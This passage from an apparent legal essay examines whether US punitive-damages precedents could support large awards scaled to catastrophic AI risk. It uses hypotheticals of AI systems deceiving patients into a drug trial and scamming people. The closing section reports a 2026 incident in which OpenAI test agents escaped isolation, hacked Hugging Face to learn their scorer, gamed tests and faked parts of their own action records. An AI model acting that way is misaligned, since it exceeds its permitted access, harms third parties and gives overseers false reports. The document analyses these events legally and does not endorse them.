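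Philip Morris appealed again. In a one-sentence order, *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. Williams* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the appeal as "improvidently granted", meaning the justices decided they should not have taken it. By then, interest had raised the award to about $150 million, according to Mauro's *The Supreme Court's $150 Million Dismissal* (2009).

Philip Morris USA's *U.S. Supreme Court Dismisses Punitive Damages Appeal* (2009) described the outcome as a refusal to review "a narrow procedural ruling by the state court". That description is accurate, though the company had an interest in playing down its defeat. *Williams* is evidence that a state supreme court can read *Campbell* to allow a ratio of 97 to 1 and that such an award can survive, but not that the U.S. Supreme Court would approve the ratio if it had to decide.

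### Why Exxon's 1-to-1 limit covers only maritime law

Unlike the bedbug case, the oil spill case involved enormous compensatory damages. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Its captain, who had been drinking heavily, had left the bridge just before a difficult turn. A jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages against Exxon, and an appeals court later halved the award.

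In *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court reduced the punitive award to $507.5 million, equal to the compensatory damages. Even the jury's original award of $5 billion was slightly under ten times that amount.

This 1-to-1 limit does not bind courts in ordinary injury cases. Federal judges develop much of maritime law themselves, so the Supreme Court could choose the limit it thought was good policy, as a state supreme court could for its own state's law. When the Court reviews an award under state law, it can decide only whether the award violates the Constitution. The opinion states this distinction, and the justices did not apply the constitutional test to Exxon's award.

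The limit was also meant for a particular kind of case. Exxon had been reckless but not malicious, had not acted mainly for profit, and had caused extensive, obvious harm. The justices repeated that higher awards may be justifiable when the harm is small or the wrongdoing is hard to detect. A developer that released an AI system for profit, and whose system then hid its misconduct, would differ from Exxon in at least two ways.

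But a footnote in the opinion is a serious problem for Weil. The Court explained that whether compensatory damages are "substantial" depends partly on whether people would sue without the prospect of punitive damages. In a class action, courts should look at the total recovery, because combining the claims already makes the lawsuit worthwhile. The $500 million in compensatory damages in Exxon was plainly substantial, so the constitutional limit in that case "may well be 1:1".

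The remark was not necessary to the decision, so lower courts don't have to follow it. But Kerr (2010) reported in a law review comment, *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker*, that lower courts had already begun to treat the decision as persuasive authority for limiting punitive damages.

The Court chose a fixed ratio mainly because punitive awards were too unpredictable. It wanted even a person who cares only about the consequences to be able to estimate the penalty in advance. It cited a study of state trials in which the median ratio of punitive to compensatory damages in jury awards was 0.62, the mean was 2.90, and the standard deviation was 13.81, so a few ratios were far higher than the rest. The Court declined to rely on mock-jury experiments, including those in the 2002 book that Feigenson reviewed, because Exxon had paid for some of the research.

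This concern carries over to constitutional cases, since due process also requires fair notice of the penalty. The Court said that wide variation might be "acceptable or even desirable" if juries and judges were working toward a generally accepted level of deterrence and reaching fairly consistent results in similar cases. A known formula like Weil's could help them do that. But if one expert's estimate of the risk is a hundred times another's, the developer still can't predict what it will owe.

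The Court also wanted defendants to face similar penalties "when they wreak like damage". Weil's formula would often produce different penalties for the same damage. If two AI systems each injured 100 patients equally badly, their developers could owe very different amounts because one system had posed a greater risk of catastrophe. Weil could reply that the developers did different things and deserve different penalties, but the Court compared defendants by the damage they did.

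State law may impose a lower limit than the Constitution does. When the justices surveyed the states in 2008, Nebraska did not allow punitive damages, Virginia capped them at $350,000, Colorado generally limited them to the amount of compensatory damages, and Ohio limited them to twice that amount in most injury cases. Under rules like these, Weil's award would fail even if due process allowed it.

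### How does a near-miss award compare?

The table compares Weil's clinical trial award with awards in the main cases, using the amounts left after any court-ordered reductions.

| Case | Compensatory damages | Punitive damages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gore* | $4,000 | $50,000 | 12.5 to 1 |
| *Mathias*, each guest | $5,000 | $186,000 | 37 to 1 |
| *Williams* | about $821,000 | $79.5 million | 97 to 1 |
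| *Campbell* | about $1 million | about $9 million | 9 to 1 |
| *Exxon* | $507.5 million | $507.5 million | 1 to 1 |
| Weil's clinical trial | $10 million | $2 billion | 200 to 1 |

Weil's ratio is about twice the one in *Williams*, but the award is 25 times as large. It is also nearly four times what Exxon had to pay in punitive damages, though the compensable harm is about one-fiftieth as large. A developer might be able to afford the award more easily than most defendants, but the Court said in *Campbell* that a defendant's wealth can't justify an award that would otherwise be unconstitutional.

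In a class action, the patients would struggle to argue that their individual losses of $100,000 are fairly modest, because the footnote in *Exxon* suggests looking at the total of $10 million. They would have a better argument that *Campbell* does not limit them to a 1-to-1 ratio. The justices thought a low ratio was appropriate there partly because the Campbells had suffered no physical injuries and their compensation for outrage and humiliation already included an element of punishment. Patients who became seriously ill after an AI system tricked them into a drug trial did suffer physical injuries.

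*Gore*'s exception for small harm doesn't fit a $10 million case very well, even if the ratio needed is only 200 to 1. It would fit better if an AI system trying to gain resources had scammed a few people out of a total of $50,000 before its operators stopped it. But if the expected harm from the catastrophe were still $2 billion, Weil's formula would require a ratio of 40,000 to 1. At the *Williams* ratio, the developer would pay less than $5 million. The exception is most useful when the injury is small, but the formula also requires the highest ratios in those cases.

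The exception for injuries that are hard to detect looks more promising, since the system in Weil's example hides what it is doing. But under Polinsky and Shavell's formula, punitive damages reach 200 times the harm only if the chance of being held liable is about one in 201, so the patients would need evidence that developers almost always escape liability for this kind of injury. Even that evidence might not be enough, because the Supreme Court gave little weight to a similar argument in *Campbell*.

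The third exception, for harm that is hard to value, could cover the indignity of being deceived into a medical experiment. That indignity might justify a larger award to the deceived patients, but it has no obvious connection to the number of people a catastrophe would have killed.

A punitive award below 200 to 1 could still affect what developers do. The developer with $100 billion in assets and insurance expects to lose only $200 million from the catastrophic risk, so it turns down a $500 million precaution. If the precaution would also prevent the patients' injuries, which are otherwise certain, their compensation adds $10 million to the cost of doing nothing. Punitive damages at nine to one add another $90 million. The total is then $300 million, and the developer still saves money by doing nothing. At the *Mathias* ratio, the total would be about $580 million, and the developer would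 pay for the precaution.

A court that followed *Mathias* or *Williams* could therefore go well above nine to one, and an award that large might be enough to prevent some catastrophes. The court would still need a reason for the particular amount. In *Mathias*, Posner wanted to make a small claim worth bringing and to stop the motel from profiting by concealment, and in *Williams*, the Oregon court wanted to punish decades of deadly fraud. Weil's figure of 200 depends on counting the expected harm from a catastrophe, and the lack of a fixed limit is not a reason to count it.

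## Can a catastrophe that did not happen count as harm in the ratio?

Weil's 200-to-1 figure compares the punitive damages with the injuries the patients actually suffered. A plaintiff could argue that the ratio should also count the catastrophe the developer risked. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court compared punitive damages with the "harm, or potential harm, to the plaintiff", and the catastrophe looks like potential harm. If a court added it to the patients' injuries, the same award could be a small multiple of the total.

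The Court used similar reasoning to uphold a punitive award in 1993. But in 2007 it said that potential harm means harm to the plaintiff. Most of the people a catastrophe would kill would not be plaintiffs.

### A $10 million award for a failed scheme

In 1984, geologists at TXO Production, an oil and gas company, concluded that drilling on a tract of about 1,000 acres would be extremely profitable. TXO acquired the drilling rights from Alliance Resources and promised it 22 percent of the revenue. TXO's lawyers then found a 1958 deed that had transferred mineral rights in the land. Past holders of those rights confirmed that the deed covered only coal, but TXO saw a chance to pay lower royalties. It paid a coal company $6,000 for a worthless claim to the oil and gas, tried to persuade a former holder of the coal rights to sign a false affidavit, and told Alliance there was a problem with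 its title. When Alliance would not renegotiate, TXO sued.

The scheme failed, so Alliance lost only the $19,000 it spent defending itself. The jury still awarded $10 million in punitive damages, 526 times as much. TXO appealed, which led to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993).

Six justices voted to uphold the award. Three of them, in an opinion by Justice John Paul Stevens, compared the award with what Alliance would have lost if the scheme had worked. Alliance estimated this loss at between $5 million and $8.3 million. The three justices suspected these figures were too high, but they thought the award acceptable even if the true figure was only $1 million, which would make the ratio 10 to 1.

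They also quoted an example from West Virginia's highest court, in which a man fires a gun wildly into a crowd and, by chance, breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. A jury could find just $10 in compensatory damages and still award thousands in punitive damages. Weil's near-miss cases are similar, because the conduct was dangerous and luck kept the harm small.

The idea is older than *TXO*. In her dissent, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor cited an English case from 1766 in which the defendant had ordered two drummers to flog the plaintiff. The drummers went easy on him, but the court still let him keep damages out of proportion to his suffering, because the drummers, not the defendant, had spared him. O'Connor had "no quarrel" with basing punitive damages on potential harm to the victim, and Justice Byron White joined her opinion. With Stevens's group, five justices accepted the principle.

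O'Connor objected that lawyers had invented the potential-harm theory after the trial. No witness had given the jury the estimate of $5 million to $8.3 million, and the jury instructions did not mention potential harm. Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed with O'Connor about the record but voted to uphold the award because TXO's senior officers had acted with malice. He warned that a case of negligence or strict liability "might present different issues". Scalia and Thomas, who did not think the Constitution limited the amount at all, cast the last two votes to uphold it.

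A near-miss trial could answer O'Connor's objection, since Weil wants experts to testify about the risk and the jury to make a finding about it. Kennedy's reservation is harder to answer, because Weil would allow these awards without malice or even carelessness. TXO was also trying to cause the loss that Stevens counted, whereas an AI developer would not be trying to cause a catastrophe.

### Whose potential harm counts?

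*TXO* did not clearly settle whether a court could count potential harm to other people. Stevens's opinion mentioned "possible harm to other victims" if similar conduct continued. In *Gore*, the U.S. Supreme Court described the ratio more narrowly, comparing punitive damages with the harm the victim would have suffered if the plan had succeeded. But it also said that BMW's policy had not threatened "any other BMW purchaser" with additional harm, which would have been irrelevant if only Gore's own losses mattered. In a footnote, the Court suggested that the "error-free portion" of the jury's verdict was $56,000, which included the losses of all 14 Alabama buyers.

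The Oregon tobacco case gave the Court a chance to decide. Mayola Williams's lawyer asked the jurors to think about how many other people like Jesse Williams there had been in Oregon over the past 40 years. The lawyer said cigarettes would kill ten of every hundred smokers and that Marlboro had a third of the market. This resembles Weil's method, which also multiplies a number of people by a probability of death. The judge refused Philip Morris's request to tell the jury not to punish the company for harming other people, who could bring their own lawsuits.

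In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), five justices held that a state may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring nonparties. Justice Stephen Breyer's majority opinion gave three reasons:

- A defendant cannot properly defend itself against the claims of absent people. Philip Morris might have shown, for example, that a particular smoker knew the danger.
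- The jury would have to guess how many victims there were, how badly they were hurt, and in what circumstances.
- No earlier decision supported the practice.

Breyer wrote that *TXO* and *Gore* did not support punishing a defendant for harm to others. In the Court's earlier cases, he explained, "the potential harm at issue was harm potentially caused the plaintiff", and *Gore* had left open the question of harm to others. A jury may still consider danger to the public when deciding how blameworthy the defendant was, but it may not punish the defendant directly for other people's injuries.

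Stevens, who had written the majority opinion in *Gore*, dissented. He saw punitive damages as a sanction for the "public harm the defendant's conduct has caused or threatened", and thought that a murderer whose bomb also injures dozens of bystanders deserves a heavier punishment than one who hurts only the intended victim. If the other justices had agreed, Weil's argument would be much stronger, because the risk of a catastrophe is a threatened public harm. Under the majority's rule, a court has to separate the danger to the 100 patients from the danger to everyone else, which accounts for almost all of Weil's $2 billion.

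### The $20 million award under four denominators

The ratio for Weil's clinical trial depends heavily on which harm the court counts. Each patient suffered $100,000 of harm and would receive $20 million in punitive damages, a ratio of 200 to 1. Suppose that the $1 trillion catastrophe would have killed 100,000 people, including every patient, at $10 million per death. If the court counted that potential harm, the ratio would be about 2 to 1.

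| What the court counts as harm | Harm per patient | Ratio | Closest support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual injury | $100,000 | 200 to 1 | The usual comparison with compensatory damages |
| The injury plus an equal share of all the expected harm | $20.1 million | about 1 to 1 | The remark about other victims in *TXO*, which *Williams* undercut |
| The injury plus the patient's own death, counted in full | $10.1 million | about 2 to 1 | *TXO* and *Gore* |
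| The injury plus the patient's own death, weighted by its 0.2% probability | $120,000 | about 167 to 1 | No direct precedent, but consistent with Weil's own method |

The 1-to-1 figure, the most favorable one for Weil, is circular. Weil's formula sets each patient's punitive damages equal to a share of the expected harm. If the court then adds the same share to the denominator, the ratio will always be slightly below 1 to 1, whatever the jury decides about the risk. A jury that put the probability at 20 percent instead of 0.2 percent would award a hundred times as much in punitive damages, but the ratio would barely change. A reviewing court therefore could not use the ratio to judge whether the award was too large. That would be a good reason to reject this denominator even without *Williams*.

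The 2-to-1 figure is consistent with the rule in *Williams*, because it counts only what the patient could have lost. It also has some support in how *TXO* measured potential harm. The West Virginia courts called TXO's claim to the oil and gas frivolous, so the claim was unlikely to win. Yet Stevens compared the award with what Alliance would have lost if the scheme had succeeded, and did not reduce that loss to reflect the chance of failure. A patient could ask a court to measure potential harm the same way.

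It is hard to justify using the probability of a catastrophe to calculate the punitive award but ignoring it when measuring the harm. Weil's award is $2 billion instead of $1 trillion only because the catastrophe had a 0.2 percent chance of happening. A patient who relies on that probability to set the award, and then counts a death as if it were certain, compares an average outcome with a worst case. Stevens's approach made more sense in *TXO*, where the punitive damages did not come from a probability calculation and the defendant wanted the larger harm to happen.

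If the court weights the patient's death by its probability, the death adds only $20,000 to the denominator and the ratio falls from 200 to 167. That is still above the 145 to 1 ratio that the Supreme Court presumed unconstitutional in *Campbell*.

A court might not count the death at all. The standard that the Supreme Court approved in 1991, and repeated in *TXO* and *Gore*, refers to the harm "likely to result" from the defendant's conduct. Few people would call a 1-in-500 outcome likely. If a court excluded the death for that reason, the ratio would go back to 200 to 1.

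### Would the patients have been among the victims?

The 2-to-1 figure also depends on the assumption that all 100 patients would have died in the catastrophe. Suppose instead that it would have killed 100,000 of the 340 million Americans at random. Each patient would have had a 1-in-3,400 chance of dying in it. Even if the court treated the catastrophe as certain, the potential harm to each patient would be only about $2,900, and the ratio would be about 194 to 1.

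Extinction avoids this problem, since it would kill every plaintiff. But it also makes the award much larger. When the value of a life is far greater than the actual injury, and the court counts each plaintiff's death in full, the ratio is roughly

expected deaths ÷ number of plaintiffs

In the clinical trial, a 0.2 percent chance of 100,000 deaths equals 200 expected deaths, and dividing by 100 patients gives a ratio of 2 to 1. In Weil's extinction example, a one-in-a-million chance of 8 billion deaths equals 8,000 expected deaths, so the ratio is about 80 to 1. If the court weighted each patient's death by its probability, the death would add only $10 to the denominator, and the ratio would stay close to 8,000 to 1.

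Counting the plaintiffs' own deaths therefore helps most when a catastrophe would have hit them and few other people. One example might be an AI system running a chemical plant next door to the plaintiffs, where an explosion would have killed mainly the neighbors. The argument helps much less with the worldwide disasters that most concern Weil.

### How have lower courts treated potential harm?

The leading California case shows how much can depend on the choice of denominator. In 1996 Lionel Simon tried to buy an office building in Los Angeles. The seller, San Paolo, signed a letter of intent to sell it for $1.1 million and promised to negotiate only with Simon. A day later it broke off the talks, and it sold the building to another group for $1 million. The jury found that there was no binding contract but that San Paolo had committed fraud, and it awarded Simon $5,000 in compensatory damages.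 After a retrial on punitive damages alone, a second jury awarded $1.7 million.

Simon's expert had valued the building at $1.5 million, so Simon claimed to have lost a $400,000 gain. The state court of appeal upheld the punitive award, which was a little over 4 times that claimed loss and 340 times the $5,000.

In *Simon v. San Paolo U.S. Holding Company, Inc.* (2005), the California Supreme Court accepted that courts may sometimes count potential harm, but held that the fraud "neither caused nor foreseeably threatened to cause" a $400,000 loss. It cut the punitive damages to $50,000, ten times the compensatory damages.

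Simon had no enforceable right to buy the building, as the Federalist Society explains, so he could not recover the lost gain. His claim did not fail simply because the gain was unlikely. The court contrasted his case with an earlier one in which a statute had stopped the plaintiff from recovering damages for real losses.

The decision still matters for near-miss cases because its test now guides California juries. According to Justia's *CACI No. 3940. Punitive Damages*, a standard jury instruction, judges should mention potential harm only if there is evidence that the defendant's conduct caused, or foreseeably threatened to cause, harm to the plaintiff that compensatory damages would not cover. A patient could argue that a catastrophe was foreseeable if the developer knew, or should have known, that it had a 0.2 percent chance of happening. The developer would answer that a small chance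 of disaster is not a threat to this particular patient. The test does not specify how large the chance must be, or whether a court should discount the harm if the chance is small.

*Simon* also makes it harder to defend an award by working backward from its size. The court of appeal had presumed that the jury found a $400,000 loss because it awarded so much. The California Supreme Court rejected this reasoning because it would allow the size of an award to be used as evidence that the award was justified. Plaintiffs in a near-miss case would be wise to ask the jury for a separate written finding on the probability of a catastrophe and the danger to each plaintiff.

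Some courts have been more willing to imagine a worse outcome. In a footnote, the California Supreme Court listed decisions that had considered uncompensated or potential harm. Several of them concerned schemes like TXO's. A Wisconsin court, for example, considered what a church would have lost if its insurer had succeeded in denying its claim in bad faith. Three others concerned accidents that could have been much worse:

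- In Georgia, a drunk driver caused a crash that cost the plaintiff only about $8,800. The court noted that she "could have died".
- In Louisiana, a train car leaking flammable gas caught fire in New Orleans. The court justified the size of the punitive award partly by observing that an explosion could have destroyed "whole city blocks" of homes.
- In Alaska, a federal judge considered what would have happened if the captain of the *Exxon Valdez* had managed to back the tanker off the reef. More oil could have escaped, causing "immense and incalculable" further harm.

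The New Orleans and Alaska cases are probably the closest precedents for Weil's proposal. In both, a judge counted the harm that a worse accident would have caused. But these decisions came before *Williams*, and only the Georgia case clearly fits its rule, because the person who could have died was the plaintiff. A court today would have to ask whether the people on those city blocks, or along the rest of the Alaskan coast, were parties to the lawsuit. In the 2008 *Exxon* decision, the U.S. Supreme Court compared the punitive damages only with the compensatory damages, although it was applying maritime law.

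According to the California court's summary, none of the three decisions estimated the probability of the worse outcome. The judges seem to have treated that outcome as a reason to accept a large award, not as an amount to enter into a formula. That reasoning would help a plaintiff defend a ratio somewhat above nine to one, but it gives little support to a figure like $20 million per patient, which depends on a precise estimate of the risk.

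The U.S. Supreme Court has been cautious about generous estimates of potential harm. According to *Simon*, the Court in *Cooper Industries* did not accept that the potential harm from Cooper's misleading advertising extended to all of Cooper's profits from the tool over five years. Accountants could check those profits, so a court that doubted that estimate would probably be more doubtful about the expected cost of a disaster caused by AI.

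### Could a class action bring in the other victims?

*Williams* may allow a court to count potential harm to every member of a class action. The majority barred punishment for harm to people "whom the parties do not represent", but the named plaintiffs in a class action represent the whole class. The judgment would also normally bind the class members, which would reduce the risk of later lawsuits punishing the developer again for the same conduct.

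A class of the 100 patients would not change the ratio, because it would multiply both the award and the harm by 100. To lower the ratio, the class would need to include many of the people whom the catastrophe would have killed. If all 100,000 of them joined, their combined harm, with each death weighted by its probability, would be $2 billion, and the ratio of Weil's award to that harm would be about 1 to 1. About 10,600 of them would bring the ratio down to nine to one.

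Nobody can list the potential victims of a disaster that didn't happen. Most of them would also have no claim, because tort law generally requires an actual injury, and they suffered only a risk that they may never have heard about. If they could sue for the risk alone, there would be much less need for Weil's proposal, since their compensatory damages could cover the expected harm directly.

A national class would also face *Gore*'s rule that a state may not use punitive damages to impose its policy on other states. The U.S. Supreme Court left open whether a state may try to change unlawful conduct in another state. A developer would argue that a state court can't make it pay punitive damages for potential deaths across the country, even if the victims are members of the class.

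### Is an unrealized catastrophe different from other nonparty harm?

The plaintiffs could instead argue that the rule in *Williams* doesn't cover these awards. The majority forbade punishment for injury that a defendant "inflicts upon nonparties", and a catastrophe that never happened has injured nobody. Breyer commented on potential harm while explaining why earlier cases did not support the widow. Her lawyer had talked about smokers who had died. A state court that liked Weil's proposal could say the comment was not necessary to the decision.

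Some of the reasons behind the rule are also weaker here. Philip Morris risked being punished twice for the same deaths because other smokers could sue, but nobody can sue over deaths that did not happen. The developer would also lose few defenses that depend on the individual victim. Philip Morris could argue that some smokers knew the danger and chose to smoke anyway, but most people threatened by an AI disaster would have made no comparable choice. The developer could still challenge the plaintiffs' experts on how likely the disaster was and how bad it would have been.

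The concern about guesswork, however, is stronger in a near-miss case, because the number of victims, their injuries and the cause of the disaster are all hypothetical. The Oregon jury could not tell exactly how many smokers had died or why, but those deaths had happened and someone could have investigated them. Breyer worried that counting harm to nonparties would make punitive damages almost "standardless" even when the victims were real, so he would probably have objected at least as strongly to counting hypothetical victims.

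Double punishment could also occur if one AI system caused near misses in several states. If every court charged the developer for the whole risk of releasing the system, the developer would pay for that risk several times. Weil's formula is meant to prevent this by dividing one total among all the plaintiffs, but that works only if the courts agree on the total and on how much harm each group of plaintiffs suffered. Separate juries hearing different experts probably wouldn't agree on both.

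A court would also have to explain away the U.S. Supreme Court's repeated references to the plaintiff's own harm. *Gore* refers to the harm or potential harm that Dr. Gore suffered, *Campbell* refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and *Williams* emphasizes those words. The argument that the rule does not apply is reasonable, but a state court that accepted it would risk reversal by the Supreme Court.

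### The patients' own danger from the drug

The patients faced another kind of potential harm that fits the precedents much more easily. They took a risky drug and became seriously ill, so they might have died of it. This resembles the Georgia drunk-driver case, and doctors could estimate the risk from medical evidence.

Suppose each patient had a 10 percent chance of dying from the drug. If a life is valued at $10 million, that risk adds $1 million of expected harm to the $100,000 injury, for a total of $1.1 million. Weil's $20 million award would then be about 18 times the harm, if the court ignored the catastrophe and weighted the patient's death by its probability. At a nine-to-one ratio, each patient could receive $9.9 million in punitive damages, and the developer would owe the group $990 million, compared with $90 million if the court counted only actual harm.

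That would recover about half of the $2 billion, but only because the AI system happened to be running a dangerous drug trial. If it had instead tricked the same people out of their savings while posing the same risk of catastrophe, there would have been no such danger to their lives to count.

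## Can the blameworthiness of the conduct justify a larger multiple?

A jury may not punish a developer for deaths that people outside the lawsuit might have suffered, but it may consider the danger to them when deciding how badly the developer behaved. This gives plaintiffs a third argument. Reprehensibility is perhaps the most important guidepost, and knowingly risking a million lives seems much worse than selling repainted cars as new, so a court might allow a much larger multiple.

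The argument is strongest against a developer that knew its system was dangerous and released it anyway. But Weil also wants these awards to reach developers that were merely careless, or not careless at all, and the argument is much weaker against them.

### The five factors in a near-miss case

The table applies the five factors from *Campbell* to two of Weil's examples, the clinical trial and the online scams.

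| Factor | Clinical trial | Online scams |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Yes, the patients became seriously ill | No, the victims lost money |
| Reckless disregard for health or safety | Only if the developer knew of the danger or ignored obvious signs of it | The same, and the danger must be to more than money |
| Financially vulnerable victims | Possible, if the system pressured poor patients | Possible |
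| Repeated conduct | 100 patients, but perhaps one decision to release | Many scams, but perhaps one decision to release |
| Malice, trickery or deceit | By the system, but not necessarily by the developer | By the system, but not necessarily by the developer |

The clinical trial clearly meets one factor and could meet all five, while the scams might meet none. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court said that one factor may not be enough to sustain a punitive award, and that the absence of all five makes any award suspect. It also told courts to presume that compensatory damages have made the plaintiff whole, and to award punitive damages only if the defendant's conduct was bad enough to warrant a further sanction.

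The deceit factor is awkward to apply because the AI system lied to the patients, but the defendant is the developer, who may not have expected it to lie. A court could treat the system's lies as the developer's own, much as it holds employers liable for what their employees do. Ramakrishnan considers this approach but thinks many courts would hesitate to make such an aggressive change. Without it, most of the plaintiffs' case depends on whether the developer was reckless.

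Even very bad conduct has supported only limited multiples. State Farm's treatment of the Campbells ended in a ratio of 9 to 1, and decades of deadly fraud by Philip Morris supported a ratio of 97 to 1 in Oregon. At the Oregon ratio, the developer in the clinical trial would owe $970 million, a little under half of Weil's $2 billion. The Oregon court also found that Philip Morris knew it was killing smokers, which is more blameworthy than knowing of a 0.2 percent chance of killing them.

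### Can a court separate blame from punishment for other people's danger?

The 2007 *Williams* decision requires states to guard against juries confusing these two uses of nonparty harm. Stevens doubted that anyone could tell them apart, writing in dissent, "This nuance eludes me." In his view, a jury that increases an award because the defendant hurt other people is punishing the defendant for hurting them.

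The difference, at least in practice, is whether jurors calculate an amount from the possible deaths. If they hear that a system could have killed thousands of people and conclude that releasing it was worse than ordinary carelessness, they are using the danger as evidence of blame. If they instead multiply the number of possible deaths by their probability and by $10 million, they are charging the developer for those deaths.

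Weil's formula scales the award with the risk of catastrophe, not with the blameworthiness of the conduct. Suppose two developers ignored the same kind of warning, but one ran a 0.2 percent risk of catastrophe and the other a 0.02 percent risk. A jury judging their character might treat them alike, but the formula would make the first pay ten times as much. Plaintiffs who rely on reprehensibility would be safer not showing the jury the formula, but then the award would no longer track the expected harm, which was the reason for making it so large.

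Plaintiffs in a near-miss case have one advantage over the Campbells. A defendant's other misconduct counts only if it resembles the conduct that hurt the plaintiff, and much of State Farm's did not. An AI developer, by contrast, could injure the patients and endanger everyone else through the same decision to release a system. The connection between the injury and the wider danger is strongest for patients whom the system deceived. If a dosing error made a patient ill, a court might decide that the catastrophic danger came from a different flaw and had little to do with that patient's case. Weil's elasticity term makes a similar distinction for economic reasons.

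### Why does Weil want to drop the recklessness requirement?

State law generally allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law that Ramakrishnan quotes, requires an "evil motive" or "reckless indifference to the rights of others".

Weil would remove the state-of-mind requirement for punitive damages in cases of catastrophic AI risk, because a developer's state of mind doesn't change the expected harm. He told AXRP that a developer that thinks a release carries a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction should wait, perhaps six months, until better tools for understanding the system are available. A jury might not find it reckless to release the system anyway. Weil concedes that removing the requirement is a lot to ask of common-law courts, partly because they could not easily drop it for AI and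 keep it for every other kind of accident.

The newer *Restatement (Third)* helps show how much the requirement would exclude. It treats people as reckless if they know of a risk, or know facts that make it obvious, and fail to take a precaution whose burden is so slight compared with the risk that the failure shows indifference. A developer that knew of the $2 billion expected harm in the clinical trial and refused to spend $5 million to remove the danger would look reckless, but one that refused to spend $500 million probably would not. If courts keep the requirement, developers will have a reason to buy cheap precautions but may still refuse expensive ones that are worth the money.

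The incentive argument for scaling punitive damages to catastrophic risk is a good one, but it does not show that the developer is more blameworthy. On a retributive view, people should be punished only if they deserve it, and only as much as they deserve. The Supreme Court accepts deterrence as a purpose of punitive damages, but it also treats them as moral condemnation, and a developer that took every reasonable precaution has done nothing that deserves condemnation. If it must still pay $2 billion in punitive damages, the payment looks more like a tax on risk than a punishment.

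Punishing a company may not achieve much retribution. Polinsky and Shavell point out that shareholders and customers may bear the cost of punitive damages while the employees who made the decision pay nothing. This doubt does not help Weil with the first guidepost, because courts applying it consider how bad the conduct was, not how useful the award would be.

Weil may need to drop the requirement less often than he thinks. He argues that negligence law cannot cover injuries that no known precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous system can itself be negligent, and that a developer who argued in its defense that it could not make the system safer "would invite a punitive damages award". If Ramakrishnan is right, existing law already covers some of the worst cases, in which a developer knew it could not control its system and released it anyway.

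Ramakrishnan also proposes letting a jury infer negligence from an AI system's obvious malfunction, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide. This would help injured people recover compensatory damages without expert evidence about the developer's precautions. But a plaintiff who won that way would have proved only negligence and would need more evidence to justify a large punitive award.

### Can a company pay for fraud it did not commit?

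The best precedent for punishing a company without proof of its own fault is *Haslip*, the 1991 decision in which the Supreme Court first upheld a punitive award under the Due Process Clause. An insurance agent named Lemmie Ruffin sold health coverage to employees of a small Alabama city, kept their premiums and let the coverage lapse. Cleopatra Haslip learned she was uninsured after she was hospitalized. A collection agency later won a judgment against her for her unpaid doctor's bill, and the judgment damaged her credit.

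The jury held Ruffin's employer, Pacific Mutual, responsible for the fraud and made it pay punitive damages. The company argued that punishing it without proof of its own fault violated due process. The Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that an insurer liable only for its own fault would have a reason to supervise its agents less closely, and that making it pay for their fraud in every case would encourage it to guard against that fraud.

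Weil could make the same argument about AI. The system in the clinical trial deceives patients while working for the developer, and the developer is best placed to supervise it. Under *Haslip*, due process does not always require proof that the company itself was at fault before a jury can award punitive damages.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Ruffin had committed deliberate fraud, so there was a human wrongdoer to condemn, and the company had received complaints about him beforehand. An AI system can behave deceptively without any person intending to deceive. The ratio in *Haslip* was also just over four to one, so the case supports allowing some punitive damages but not a multiple of 200.

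Many states restrict punitive damages more than the Constitution requires. California, for example, requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, although conscious disregard for other people's safety can count as malice. When the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must be at fault. A junior engineer's mistake is not enough, nor is deception by an AI system if nobody in management knew about it.

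### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody was physically injured, but the incident is a useful test because there is now a detailed public record of what the agents did and some evidence of what OpenAI knew beforehand.

OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models (OpenAI, 2026). According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises, some of which were accidentally impossible, and the agents looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. They seem to have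 attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, although they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They also learned to fake parts of the records of their own actions, and METR found small-scale faking in roughly 7 percent of the records it evaluated.

METR's findings concern the agents, but a court assessing reprehensibility would look more at the people at OpenAI. METR focused on the week of July 7 to July 13 and did not examine the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's own investigation.

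The best evidence of what OpenAI knew comes from the company itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that, by OpenAI's account, an internal team saw in late May that models were reaching the open internet from their supposedly sealed test environment. A monitoring tool raised another alert on June 27, but the testing continued. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledged that its production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe.

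The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, goes further. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, that it misled the public about its precautions, and that it deliberately leaves out or removes protections during experiments. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

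The state has yet to prove these allegations. In Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

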